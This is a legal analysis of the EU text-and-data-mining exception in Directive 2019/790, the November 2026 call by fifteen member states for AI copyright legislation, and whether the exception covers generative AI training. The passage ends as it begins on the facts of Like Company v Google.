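# The November 2026 member-state copyright note and the EU text-and-data-mining exception

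## What EU copyright law allows for text and data mining

In a November 2026 note, Germany and fourteen other EU member states asked the European Commission to propose new copyright rules for artificial intelligence as soon as possible. Hesse reported in *KI und Urheberrecht* (2026) that Germany's minister of state for culture, Wolfram Weimer, pressed the request at a meeting of EU culture and media ministers in Brussels on 20 November, with France, Poland and Spain among the supporters. Whether the EU needs such rules depends largely on Article 4 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), which lets anyone copy works for automated analysis unless the rights holder has opted out.

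### Directives, exclusive rights and exceptions

A directive is an EU law that sets a result each member state must achieve through its own legislation. A Hungarian publisher who objects to copying therefore sues under Hungarian law, and the Hungarian court can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret the directive. Member states had until 7 June 2021 to write the 2019 directive into national law, according to European Sources Online's *Directive (EU) 2019/790 on copyright and related rights*. According to the official summary, EUR-Lex's *Copyright and related rights in the Digital Single Market*, the 2019 directive updates 11 older copyright directives but does not replace them.

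The right at stake comes from one of those older laws, Directive 2001/29 on copyright in the information society. Article 2 gives authors and certain other rights holders the exclusive right to authorise or prohibit reproduction (copying). The right covers direct or indirect, temporary or permanent, and whole or partial copies, made by any means and in any form, as *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) sets out. Advocates General advise the Court of Justice before it rules, and Maciej Szpunar's opinion of 3 November 2026 concerns *Like Company v Google*, the Court's first case on generative AI.

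That wording can cover a copy that no person ever looks at. A file that a server holds for a few seconds can count, and so can a single paragraph. IPKat, a blog on intellectual property law, noted that another Advocate General also treated incidental copies as copies in an opinion.

The right has limits. Copyright protects how an author expresses something, but not the underlying facts, so a program that collects only football scores needs no permission under copyright law. Recital 9 of the 2019 directive confirms this. (Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no rights on their own.) The same recital preserves an older exception for temporary copies, such as those a browser makes while loading a page. Neither limit helps a company much if it is assembling a lasting dataset.

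Two neighbouring rights can also apply to mining. The maker of a database can forbid others to extract substantial parts of it, and since 2019 press publishers have had their own right over the online use of their publications by internet services.

A copyright exception allows a defined use without a licence, and the rights holder cannot forbid that use as long as it meets the exception's conditions. If any condition is not met, the exclusive right applies in full. Each exception covers only particular rights. An exception to the reproduction right does not allow anyone to publish the copy, because making a work available to the public is a separate exclusive right with its own exceptions.

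Besides meeting its own conditions, every exception in this part of the 2019 directive must pass all three parts of the three-step test, which Article 7(2) imports from the 2001 law. The exception may apply only in certain special cases, which rules out a general permission to copy. It may not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, meaning the ways in which rights holders ordinarily sell or license it. It also may not unreasonably prejudice their legitimate interests, so they may have to bear some loss, but not a disproportionate one. A rule that let students copy whole textbooks would have a clear purpose but fail the second step, because textbook publishers make their money by selling to students. A mining use could therefore satisfy every condition in Article 4 and, at least in principle, still fall outside the exception.

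### Where copies arise when a company builds a generative model

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or sound using patterns extracted from very large collections of existing material. Copying happens at several points in this process, and legal arguments often conflate them. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a commentary on a German judgment, objects to treating "training" as a single act and distinguishes at least five stages.

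The process usually begins with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and downloads what it finds. Each download puts a copy on the developer's machines. Developers rely heavily on this kind of automated collection, according to CMS's *EUIPO unpacks copyright risks in the age of GenAI*, a law firm's summary of research by the EU's intellectual property office.

To build the dataset, engineers then strip out menus and advertisements, delete duplicates, discard pages they consider poor, and convert the remaining text into tokens, short fragments of words that the software handles as numbers. This creates further copies of both the cleaned text and the token sequences. The Wolters Kluwer commentary criticises stretching copyright to cover AI, but it accepts that these are ordinary copies on disk and in memory and that this stage looks much like classic reproduction. A second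 company that downloads the finished dataset makes new copies and needs its own legal basis for them.

During training, the software feeds the tokens through the model in batches, and a language model typically has to predict the next token. After each batch, the software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its predictions. The copies in memory at this stage may be brief, but little dispute remains that training involves reproduction. Szpunar concluded that using works for training involves acts of reproduction, and he considered the preparatory stages together with training itself. De la Vega (2026), in *Copyright and AI training*, a report for the European Audiovisual Observatory, likewise describes massive acts of reproduction, along with extraction from databases.

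The legal status of the finished model is more disputed. In November 2025, in a case brought against OpenAI by GEMA, the German collecting society for music, the Munich Regional Court held that a model which has memorised a work contains a reproduction of it in its weights. Okoń recounts the ruling in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* and questions whether "reproduction" fits, since the weights encode the work only as probabilities and nobody can perceive it there. If the Munich court is right, copying continues for as long as the model exists, even after the company deletes its dataset.

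Finally, copying can occur when a chatbot answers a question. The model can repeat a memorised passage, or the chatbot can fetch a web page and pass its text to the model, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. The fetched page is a new copy, separate from any made for training. An answer that reproduces recognisable text also communicates the work to the public, which engages a different right. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025), a doctrinal analysis of the *Like Company* case, makes the same distinction, placing training under the reproduction right and the distribution of outputs under the right of communication to the public. An exception for copying can therefore cover crawling, dataset assembly and training, but it cannot authorise a chatbot to communicate the work to its users.

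### The two mining exceptions

Article 2(2) defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, including but not limited to patterns, trends and correlations. Recital 8 also mentions sounds and images. The definition sets no limit on scale and does not exclude commercial work. When the Hungarian presidency of the Council consulted governments in 2024, the question they raised most often was whether the definition covers the training of generative models, according to the Council of the European Union's *Policy questionnaire on the relationship between generative Artificial Intelligence and copyright* (2024).

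Article 3, the research exception, covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions. Research organisations are universities and their libraries, research institutes, and other bodies whose primary goal is scientific research or teaching that includes it. They must work on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all their profits in research, or pursue a public-interest mission recognised by a member state. A body does not qualify if a company with decisive influence over it has preferential access to its results. Cultural heritage institutions are publicly accessible libraries and museums, archives, and film or audio heritage institutions. Under recital 11, both groups may work with private partners and use the partners' tools.

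These users may copy works and extract material from databases to mine them for scientific research. They must store the copies with an appropriate level of security, and they may keep them for research purposes, including verifying results later. Rights holders cannot opt out. They may protect their servers, for example by checking users' IP addresses, but only as far as the security and integrity of the system require.

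Anyone, including businesses, public bodies and individuals, can rely on Article 4, the general exception, for any purpose, as long as they copy in order to mine. Unlike Article 3, it also covers computer programs, which matters to anyone who mines source code. Users may keep their copies for as long as mining requires. The article sets no fixed period and has no secure storage rule like the one for researchers.

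Both exceptions require lawful access. For researchers, under recital 14, this covers access under an open access policy, through a contract such as a subscription, or by other lawful means, as well as access to content that is freely available online. For everyone else, under recital 18, the user must have accessed the work lawfully, and this includes works made available to the public online. An ordinary open web page seems to qualify under that wording. However, according to the Council of the European Union's summary, several member states worried about a reading in which online availability alone counts as lawful access.

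The opt-out is the main difference between the general exception and the research one. Under Article 4(3), the general exception applies only if the rights holder has not expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner". For content that is publicly available online, the article gives machine-readable means as an example, and recital 18 mentions metadata and a website's terms and conditions. For other content, a contract or a unilateral declaration can be enough. Which signals count in practice is disputed. If the opt-out is valid, the general exception no longer covers the work, and anyone who wants to copy it for mining needs a licence or another exception. Article 4(4) leaves Article 3 unaffected, so researchers can still mine the work under the research exception.

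Article 7(1) makes any contract term contrary to Article 3 unenforceable, but it does not cover Article 4. A journal publisher therefore cannot enforce a subscription term that bars a university from mining its journals for research, as Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* points out in its commentary on the two articles. The publisher can enforce the same term against a pharmaceutical company.

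White and Bogataj Jančič oversimplify a little when they write in *Articles 3-4 Text and data mining*, a guide for the library association LIBER and the advocacy group Communia, that technical protection cannot block the research exception either. The directive does not give researchers a right to break digital locks. Rights holders should first find voluntary ways to let users benefit from the exceptions, and member states must step in where rights holders fail to do so. Article 7(2) extends this arrangement to the general exception.

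Under Article 4, a company that meets the conditions owes the rights holder no payment. This was a choice, since in Article 5 the same legislators allowed member states to provide fair compensation for digital uses in teaching. Recital 17 goes further and says member states should not provide compensation for uses under the directive's text and data mining "exceptions", in the plural. Its reasoning is odd, because it claims that harm to rights holders will be minimal since only bodies engaged in scientific research benefit, which is true of Article 3 but plainly untrue of Article 4.

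### How a research bill acquired a general exception

The most likely explanation for that mismatch is the bill's history. The Commission's 2016 proposal contained a mandatory mining exception for research but no comparable exception for other users. Parliament and the member states' governments began negotiations in October 2018 and reached an informal agreement on 13 February 2019. The agreed text contained a second mandatory exception. Parliament approved it on 26 March, in a resolution titled *Copyright in the Digital Single Market* (2019), and the Council approved it on 15 April.

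De la Vega quotes Parliament's explanation at the time, that the legislators had added the general exception to contribute to "the development of data analytics and artificial intelligence". The more modest reason in Recital 18 is that businesses and public bodies were already mining on a large scale but could not be sure that the old exception for temporary copies covered this.

Parliament's statement is strong evidence that legislators had AI in mind, but weaker evidence that they were thinking of generative AI. De la Vega notes that the directive does not mention artificial intelligence and predates the wave of generative tools of 2022 and 2023. A legislator who wanted to help AI in 2019 may well have been thinking of software that sorts, detects and predicts.

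### One news article, step by step

Suppose a company's crawler copies one article from a newspaper's website into a dataset. Anyone can read the website without paying or logging in, and the newspaper has posted no reservation of rights.

The company has made a reproduction, so it needs either permission or an exception. The journalist's copyright in the text clearly applies, but the newspaper's separate right as a press publisher may not, because that right covers only online uses and Szpunar considers that training a language model is not an online use.

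The next question is the company's purpose. Charting how often newspapers mention inflation is text and data mining under any reading of the definition in Article 2(2). Whether training a chatbot also counts depends on how broadly that definition is read. Szpunar advised that training generally falls within the exception, but the judges have not yet decided. The rest of the example assumes that he is right.

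The company has lawful access because the newspaper made the page public. Copying the article is a reproduction, which Article 4 covers, and no opt-out prevents it. The company may therefore copy the article without permission or payment, unless the three-step test excludes this kind of use.

The company can easily defend keeping the article while it is still analysing the dataset or training on it. A firm that plans to train a successor model next year could argue that it still needs the text for mining, but it is unclear under Article 4 whether that argument would succeed. The exception does not cover a firm that turns the dataset into a reading archive for its staff. It also does not cover posting the dataset on the web, because Article 4 allows copying and extraction but not distribution.

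A company that bypasses an article's paywall does not have lawful access, so the exception does not apply. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on Szpunar's opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), gives a paywall as an example of an effective technical measure and treats bypassing it as unlawful access. That passage concerns chatbots that fetch articles to answer questions, but the same reasoning seems to apply to crawlers that collect training data. A company that buys a subscription does have lawful access, but it must comply with any clause in the terms that prohibits mining.

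If a crawler copies a newspaper's subscriber-only article from a pirate site where anyone can read it, the better reading is that the Article 4 exception does not apply, although neither Article 4 nor the recitals on mining mention pirated copies. Recital 18 requires that the user accessed the work lawfully, and this condition would protect very little if a stranger's infringement were enough to satisfy it. The three-step test also supports this reading, because free copying from pirate sites directly reduces subscription sales. A company could argue otherwise by citing the phrase in recital 14 about content that is freely available online.

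**The newspaper has opted out.** The open page carries a valid machine-readable reservation against mining, so the general exception does not apply, whatever the purpose of the company's project. The company needs a licence even for the inflation chart if making it involves copying the article beyond what the exception for temporary copies allows. The reservation does not affect other uses, such as reading the page or quoting from it in scholarship under the ordinary rules.

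**A university copies the article.** A research group at a public university wants the text for a study of political language. It can use Article 3, so neither the newspaper's reservation nor a ban on mining in the website's terms has any effect on it. The group must store its copy securely and may keep it so that others can check the findings. Like the company, it needs lawful access, so it can't use the pirate site either.

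The research exception in Article 3 can cover making a dataset for AI training, according to a regional court decision recorded in the Council of the European Union's summary. But Article 3 exempts only copies made by research organisations and heritage institutions. If the company from the start of the example downloads the university's dataset to build a commercial chatbot, it makes its own copies outside any research partnership and has to rely on Article 4, so the newspaper's opt-out applies again.

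## What Germany and fourteen other states asked for

The fifteen governments asked the Commission to propose legislation as soon as possible to strengthen copyright "in the AI age". *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung* (Schlinger, 2026), an article in the German music trade magazine MusikWoche, attributes that wording to Weimer's office. It is less clear what else all fifteen agreed on. Hesse attributes the demand for appropriate payment to the participating states, but attributes three further demands to Weimer: more transparency about training data, better ways to enforce copyright, and continued lawful access to works for AI companies.

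Neither account quotes the states on Article 4, the opt-out or the review of the 2019 directive. A government could have signed the request as described whether it wants to keep the general exception or abolish it, so the fifteen signatures are weak evidence of what any of these states thinks about text and data mining.

### The five demands

The states urgently ask for a legislative proposal but leave its content open. The Commission could strengthen copyright by narrowing Article 4, by adding a duty to pay while leaving Article 4 alone, or by changing only the rules of evidence in court. Weimer's office described the initiative as one for a "better copyright environment for creativity and innovation in Europe". The wording resembles the name of a Commission consultation that had closed on 3 November, "Copyright and Creativity and Innovation", as given in *Key Issues* (2026), a submission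 by Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the open licences of that name. This suggests that the states wanted to speed up a process already under way. The Commission has no duty to end that process with a bill. Article 30 of the 2019 directive requires it only to review the directive, no sooner than 7 June 2026, and to report its findings.

On payment, Weimer's office spoke of a framework that could secure appropriate remuneration for authors and rights holders in return for the creative work on which AI largely draws. Hesse said they should receive appropriate payment when their content goes into AI. Both versions cover training and are loose enough to also cover a chatbot that fetches an article to answer a question. Neither specifies who would pay, how to calculate the sum, or whether a rights holder could turn down the money and forbid the use.

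How far current law already meets this demand depends on the opt-out. Suppose two photographers post their pictures on open websites, and only the first validly opts out. An AI company that wants her pictures must agree a price with her, but it can copy the second photographer's pictures for free if Article 4 covers generative training, as the Advocate General advised. If the Court of Justice follows that advice, only a change in the law can get the second photographer paid. If the Court disagreed, the company would need a licence from both photographers, and the second would gain bargaining power without new legislation.

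The directive already contains similar language about payment in Article 18, which entitles authors and performers to "appropriate and proportionate remuneration" when they license or transfer their rights. This helps a novelist whose publisher licenses her books to an AI company, but not one whose books were copied under Article 4, because that copying requires no licence.

Weimer also called for more transparency about training data. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, already requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Article 4 of the copyright directive does not require anyone to disclose mining. Weimer presumably wants more than the summary, perhaps a list of works or websites, but the reported wording is no more specific.

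According to Hesse, Weimer wanted better means of enforcing *existing* copyright, which implies that rights holders already have the rights they need but cannot enforce them effectively. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* that a claimant has to prove that a work ended up in the training data, and can usually do so only if the work is recognisable in the system's output. A photographer whose opt-out a company ignored may therefore have a good claim but no way to prove it. The EU could address that through rules on evidence without changing Article 4. But better enforcement does not help someone who never opted out, since a company that complies with the exception has not infringed.

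By contrast, the demand for continued lawful access protects AI companies. It also matters most for the future of the general exception, and it can be read in at least two ways. "Lawful access" is a condition of Article 4, so Weimer may have meant that companies should remain free to mine works they can lawfully access. That would point towards keeping the exception and attaching a payment to it. But a company with a licence also has lawful access. On that reading, the EU could remove the exception for generative AI and companies could still use the works legally, at greater expense. The word "continue" slightly favours the first reading, since it suggests keeping something that companies have now, but it is weak evidence of Weimer's position, let alone that of fourteen other governments.

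In the statement Schlinger quotes, Weimer also asked for "fair conditions of competition". This could mean fairness for human creators who compete with machine-made content, or for European AI companies whose rivals train models under laxer rules abroad, and the two concerns call for different legislation.

### Eleven states, then fifteen

The reported number of signatories rose in the week of the ministers' meeting. On 17 November, Euronews counted Germany and ten others (*'Time for action'*, 2026). By 20 November, Weimer's office counted Germany and fourteen others. The simplest explanation is that four more governments had joined.

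Hesse names France, Poland and Spain as supporters of the German initiative, and Schlinger adds Austria and the Netherlands. With Germany, that makes six of the fifteen signatories. Neither report names the other nine. The most likely are Estonia, Greece, Portugal, Slovenia and Slovakia, which all signed a note with Germany on the same subject in May. Even if all five signed again, four signatories would remain unidentified.

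Szczepanski (2026), in *AI and Copyright*, reported that France, one of the six, stood out at the culture ministers' meeting in May for its minimal involvement, and that its minister did not attend. Six months later, France supported a request for legislation. Poland and the Netherlands were also among the supporters in November but not among the signatories in May.

### The German-led call of 3 December

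Two weeks after the meeting, news agencies reported that thirteen member states wanted AI companies to pay creators. According to the Slovak agency TASR, the states urged the Commission to consider a statutory right to remuneration for creators whose works are used in developing AI (Teraz.sk, *Trinásť krajín EÚ navrhuje, aby firmy vyvíjajúce AI platili umelcov*, 2026). The French trade publication Satellifacts, drawing on the agency AFP, wrote that they had acted on Germany's initiative and wanted the EU to revise its copyright rules to require such payment (*UE / Droit d'auteur*, 2026).

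This was probably a separate text from the November note. The agencies treated it as news on 3 December, the number of states is different, and the request is more specific. If it was the same text, either two governments withdrew their names within a fortnight or one of the counts is wrong. Still, Germany led both efforts, and Satellifacts' description would fit the November request almost as well. Neither summary lists the thirteen, so it is unclear how many besides Germany were among the fifteen.

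If TASR's summary is accurate, the December call adds a legal form to the demand for payment: a statutory remuneration right, which entitles creators to money for a use they cannot forbid. Such a right can coexist with an exception such as Article 4, whereas a demand for licences would require the EU to narrow the exception. The thirteen therefore seem to have moved towards payment in exchange for access, although asking the Commission to "consider" such a right is gentler than asking for a bill as soon as possible.

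The accounts also differ on who would benefit. In November, Weimer's office referred to authors and rights holders, which include publishers and record companies, while TASR refers only to creators. TASR's wording could be headline shorthand, but the difference would matter to publishers.

Germany's own plan does not quite match the December call either. According to Cornelißen, the German government's reply to the Commission's consultation proposes that providers pay when their systems generate content in the EU that competes with human work, whether or not a particular work is recognisable in the output. Germany's justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, had outlined this idea on 9 November, eleven days before the culture ministers met. TASR's summary of the call instead ties the payment to the use of works in developing AI, which is closer to a charge on training. Either the summary is imprecise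 or, to win twelve partners, Germany accepted a different basis for payment.

### Why the request binds nobody

Hesse points out that the initiative creates no new duties for AI providers. With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose EU legislation. Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, can then amend and adopt it. The note from the fifteen states therefore does not change Article 4.

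Governments can make a more formal request under Article 241 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the Council ask the Commission for a proposal if a simple majority, 14 of the 27 member states, agrees. The Commission may decline but must give its reasons. Fifteen states would be enough for such a request. Fifteen is also the minimum number of states for a qualified majority, which has a population test as well. Hesse and Schlinger describe an approach by a group of states, without a Council vote.

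Schlinger describes the signatories as fifteen culture ministers, whose job is to speak for the cultural sector. In Germany the justice ministry is responsible for copyright, which is why Hubig and not Weimer presented the payment plan. Other governments divide the work in their own ways, and an economy ministry that wants to attract AI companies may disagree with a culture ministry. Each government will have to settle on one position when a bill arrives, and that position may differ from its culture minister's.

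Before the November meeting, the Commission had promised to review the law but had not promised a bill. In April 2026 it told Parliament that it would review EU copyright legislation and hold a public consultation in the summer, according to the Council of the EU's *On the necessity of assessing the EU copyright legal framework* (2026), the note that Germany and seven other states presented in May. On 29 September the Commission announced a targeted consultation and gave respondents five weeks to reply, according to The Brussels Times's *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). The eight states also expected an AI strategy for the cultural and creative sectors in the first quarter of 2027, which could announce a bill but would not itself change the law.

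### How governments moved from questions to a request

In 2024 the Hungarian presidency sent governments a questionnaire on generative AI and copyright. The Council of the European Union's summary of the replies, dated 6 December 2024, went to the national officials in its copyright working party.

(The presidency of the Council rotates between member states every six months, and the government that holds it chairs most meetings and has some control over their agenda.)

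Preliminary discussions continued under the Polish presidency in the first half of 2025. Denmark took over in July and turned the discussion towards licensing. In a questionnaire, it asked governments what they had learned from the press publishers' right in Article 15 of the 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market (CDSM), and how to foster a well-functioning licensing framework in the age of AI. The two subjects are related because Article 15 was an earlier attempt to make internet companies pay for content, by giving publishers a right they could license. A draft summary of the replies, the Council of the EU's *Policy questionnaire regarding lessons learned on Article 15 of the CDSM Directive* (2025), is dated 12 November 2025. The presidency revised that summary and then drew on it for the Council's stocktaking paper.

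The choice of licensing as a topic is a modest sign that positions are shifting. A government can support more licensing and still be satisfied with Article 4, since rights holders who opt out can already sell licences. But a licensing market is difficult to build while companies can copy most of what they want for free, so anyone who studies licensing will soon have to consider free copying too.

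On 10 March 2026 Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI, with 460 votes in favour. Two months later, Austria, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Portugal, Slovenia, Slovakia and Spain presented their note to the culture ministers under "any other business", the part of the agenda where delegations can raise a subject without asking for a decision.

Most of the note's three pages are quotations from the resolution. The eight states repeated Parliament's figure of about 8 million jobs in the cultural and creative sector, and its estimates that the sector produces about 4% of EU value added and 6.9% of GDP. Value added makes up most of GDP, so the two shares can hardly cover the same businesses. Parliament presumably took them from studies that define the sector differently. The states also quoted Parliament's view that current copyright law is "insufficient" for licensing protected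 material to generative AI, and that an additional legal framework should clarify the rules.

In their own words, the eight states asked for much less. They saw a need for a thorough assessment of the EU copyright framework and an exchange of views on which proposals to take forward. The text and data mining exception comes up only in a quotation from Parliament, which accuses AI providers of not complying with rights holders' opt-outs. A state could endorse that complaint about companies breaking the rules of Article 4 and still think the rules themselves are good.

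The ministers' debate on 12 May went further than the paper. It lasted nearly an hour, according to Szczepanski, and several ministers called on the Commission to reopen the copyright question thoroughly. Agence Europe's *Eight EU countries in favour of fair remuneration for AI* reports that Spain's culture minister, Ernest Urtasun, raised specific legal issues, including the need to clarify the scope of the provision that allows people to reproduce protected works under certain conditions. That description fits Article 4 better than any other part of the 2019 directive. Urtasun's remark is the clearest evidence that a later signatory of the November note is targeting the general exception, but clarifying its scope could mean confirming that it covers AI training as easily as denying it.

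Agence Europe's headline implied that the eight states' note demanded remuneration. The note makes no such demand and does not contain the word, though ministers may well have discussed payment when they met. The November demands need careful handling because their wording comes from Weimer's office and press reports, which could also differ from the text of the November note.

Between May and November, the number of states rose from eight to fifteen, and they went from asking for an assessment to asking for a bill. Parliament's vote came before both notes, so it can't by itself explain the change. The consultation may have contributed, since once the Commission had asked for evidence, governments had less reason to call for an assessment and more reason to press for what should follow it.

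### Reactions

The organisations that collect royalties for authors were delighted with the November initiative. Tobias Holzmüller, chief executive of GEMA, called it a significant step. As Schlinger reports, he wrote on LinkedIn that Europe was finally moving ahead with legislation against AI's "theft" of protected content, and he thanked Weimer for leading the effort. GEMA has an obvious interest, because as a collecting society it would probably handle some of the money, and it is the claimant in the Munich case against OpenAI. "Theft" is also too broad a word for everything AI companies copy. It may fit copying from pirate sites or in defiance of a valid opt-out, but if Article 4 covers training, it does not fit the copying of open pages whose owners have not reserved their rights.

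GESAC, the umbrella organisation of European authors' collecting societies, called the ministers' joint statement a strong signal and read it as showing that governments increasingly recognise that protecting authors' rights and income requires legislation. That description is fair, since the states did ask for legislation in November. GESAC (2026) had described the May meeting more generously, announcing that member states had called for a "rapid and ambitious EU policy response". Some ministers evidently had, but their joint paper had asked only for an assessment.

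Schlinger reports reactions only from the rights holders' side. The closest evidence of a different view is Creative Commons' submission to the Commission's consultation, dated 19 October, a month before the note. Creative Commons agrees with the states that there are problems, and it cites legal uncertainty about both mining exceptions, opt-outs without an agreed standard, and AI developers who disregard existing signals. But it opposes a remuneration right and prefers a levy that would pay into a general fund for the open information ecosystem. It also wants the EU to develop ways of applying the AI Act's existing transparency obligation.

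Its objection has some force against the demand for payment to individual creators, since much of what AI companies collect comes from people who publish without expecting a fee. The objection is weaker when applied to songwriters or news publishers who depend on selling their work. The fifteen states' wording does not distinguish between the two groups.

### The demands and present law

The table lists each demand with the provisions it concerns. The last column assumes that Article 4 covers generative training, a question the Court of Justice has not yet decided.

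| Demand | Who made it, as reported | Provisions it touches | How far present law meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legislative proposal as soon as possible | All fifteen states (Schlinger, Hesse) | Article 30 of the 2019 directive, on the review | The Commission must review the directive and report, but need not propose a bill |
| Appropriate payment | The participating states (Hesse); Weimer's office uses similar words (Schlinger) | Article 4 and recital 17; Article 18, on authors' contracts | Rights holders who opt out can charge for a licence; others have no claim to payment |
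| More transparency about training data | Weimer (Hesse) | Article 53 of the AI Act; Article 4 has no such duty | Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary, but not a list of every work |
| Better enforcement of existing copyright | Weimer (Hesse) | Article 4(3), on the opt-out; Directive 2004/48, on the enforcement of intellectual property rights | Rights holders can sue, but often struggle to prove that a company used their work |
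| Continued lawful access for AI companies | Weimer (Hesse) | Article 4(1) and recital 18 | Companies can mine works that they lawfully access, unless the rights holder has opted out; otherwise they need a licence or another exception |

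## Whether the exception covers the training of generative AI

The demand for payment depends largely on whether Article 4 lets companies train generative models on works whose owners have not opted out. The argument that it does has four premises: training copies works; it copies them to analyse them and generate information; EU legislators wrote the 2024 AI Act on the assumption that the exception applies; and the three-step test does not exclude this use. Szpunar reached the same conclusion in his opinion of 3 November 2026, though he warned that some of his views on training were provisional. A year earlier, the Munich Regional Court took a narrower view in a case about song lyrics.

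### Training copies works

Few people still dispute that training generative AI involves copying works. Both sides need this premise, because without a copy rights holders would have nothing to sue over and AI companies would not need an exception.

The point at which copying ends is harder to identify. Article 4 lets users keep copies only for as long as mining requires. If training leaves a retrievable copy of a song in the model's weights, the exception might therefore cover the dataset but not the model.

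The usual reply is that a model stores statistics about works, and that the occasional memorised passage is an accident. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on copyright law, suggests treating such passages as incidental inclusions. The 2001 directive allows member states to permit the incidental inclusion of a work in other material, such as a painting in the background of a film scene. That might excuse a stray sentence in a model, but it is much less convincing for a complete lyric that anyone can obtain by asking for it.

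### Training analyses works to generate information

Training a language model fits the literal definition of text and data mining. During training, the model's weights come to record which tokens tend to follow which others in a given context, and these regularities are the "patterns" and "correlations" that Article 2(2) mentions. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* likewise argues that copying lawfully accessible data while developing an algorithm that estimates probabilities is mining under the directive. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, Szpunar examined the exception's wording, context and purpose and concluded that it generally permits training on protected works.

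A serious objection is that training takes in expression as well as information. A program that counts how often newspapers mention inflation no longer needs the journalists' sentences after counting. A language model has to learn word order and phrasing from the sentences themselves, because its developer wants it to write. Critics can therefore argue that training exploits the expression that copyright protects, and that "information" is the wrong word for what the model learns.

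But expression can be the subject of mining. A scholar who identifies an anonymous novelist by counting how often she uses "upon" is studying her style, and it would be odd to deny that this is text and data mining. Recital 8 also covers sounds and images, which often contain few facts to extract. The definition must therefore include information *about* expression, such as a table of word frequencies. A stored chorus is different because it is the expression itself. The objection seems too broad as an argument against all training, but it is a strong argument against memorisation.

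Article 4, unlike the research exception, does not restrict what users do with the information they generate. This makes another possible objection less persuasive, namely that a chatbot developer wants only a machine that produces text, not information.

### The AI Act refers to the opt-out

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the 2019 directive. The only legal effect of such an opt-out is to remove a work from the general exception. If the exception never applied to building these models, there would be little reason to make their providers look for opt-outs. Recital 105 of the Act adds that developers may use text and data mining techniques extensively to retrieve and analyse content.

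However, the legislators of 2019 probably did not foresee chatbots, and the AI Act did not amend the definition they wrote. Under Recital 105, using protected content requires permission unless an exception applies, which leaves open whether one does. The AI Act can show what legislators believed in 2024, but it is weaker evidence of what they enacted in 2019.

Still, laws often cover technology that their drafters did not foresee. The 2001 reproduction right applies to files in cloud storage, which hardly anyone used at the time. The 2019 definition is also open-ended. Parliament and the Council adopted both laws, so a court has good reason to read them together.

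However, the duty in the AI Act would still make sense if the exception covered crawling and preparing a dataset but not the training that follows, because developers mostly encounter opt-outs when they collect data. The Munich court drew roughly that line. The AI Act is therefore better evidence that the exception covers collection than that it covers everything afterwards, although it would be strange to let companies assemble a training set that they may not train on.

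### The three-step test

IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) stresses that courts should apply the three-step test's requirements in order. The order matters because paying rights holders can reduce the prejudice they suffer, which is relevant at the third step, but does not obviously save a use that has already failed the second. Szpunar took the steps in turn and found that none calls for a narrower reading of Article 4.

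**A special case.** Szpunar accepted that training passes this step. A sceptic could object that copying a large part of the public web is not a special case at all. The best defence is that this step concerns how clearly the law confines a use, and a clearly confined use can still involve a huge number of copies. Article 4 allows a company to copy only for text and data mining, requires it to have lawful access, and excludes works whose owners have opted out.

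Advocate General Szpunar found no conflict with the normal exploitation of works, but this is the point on which his critics have the strongest grounds to disagree. A training copy that nobody reads does not replace the sale of a book. However, some rights holders now sell licences for training. According to Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Szpunar himself accepted that a market for such licences exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. If selling training licences has become a normal way to earn money from a work, an exception that undercuts those sales seems to conflict with normal exploitation.

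The outputs may also compete with the works. If customers use them as substitutes, critics can argue that training conflicts with the works' normal exploitation. Wolters Kluwer's *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room* connects the test with market dilution, the idea that large numbers of machine-made works can reduce demand for human ones even if no output copies any of them. A photographer who sells stock pictures of office meetings loses a sale when a customer generates one instead, whether or not it resembles any of hers.

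The main reply, which the Advocate General also gave in a passage that Schrepel cites, is that copyright does not protect anyone against competition as such. The generated picture takes the sale in the same way that another photographer's picture would. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta funded, adds that copyright still applies to what a trained system generates, so authors can sue over outputs that copy their work. But such suits do little about dilution, where the harm comes from the number of outputs and no single one infringes.

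The argument from lost licence fees is partly circular. A rights holder loses a training fee only if the law entitles her to charge one, and every exception costs somebody a fee in that sense. Rights holders who want to sell licences can also opt out of the exception, though how much this helps them depends on how well the opt-out works in practice.

**No unreasonable prejudice.** Szpunar found that training does not unreasonably prejudice rights holders. His view that individual licensing would involve considerable transaction costs, which Schrepel also records, is most relevant to this step. If a blog post is worth a few cents as training data, negotiating a licence costs more than the licence itself. But high transaction costs can also justify a tariff, which would at least pay the blogger something. Szpunar remarked elsewhere in the opinion that a tariff may be better than individual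 licensing when these costs are high.

The factual basis for this is thin. Schrepel reviewed the whole opinion and found 34 points that make claims about the market, 18 of them without a source. The only figure is a statistic about searches that end without a click, which Google disputes. Nobody has given the Court a measurement of how far generated works displace human ones. The judges could therefore most easily disagree with their Advocate General on the three-step test. They could also limit any disagreement to certain uses, since *Lost in (incidental) memorization* is probably right that the test calls for a case-by-case assessment. For example, a company that trains on songs in order to sell songs is in a weaker position than one that trains a translation tool on the same lyrics.

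### The dispute in Like Company v Google

Like Company runs several Hungarian web portals. One of them, balatonkornyeke.hu, publishes free articles about Lake Balaton and earns its money from advertising. In July 2023 it reported that Kozsó, a Hungarian singer, wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake.

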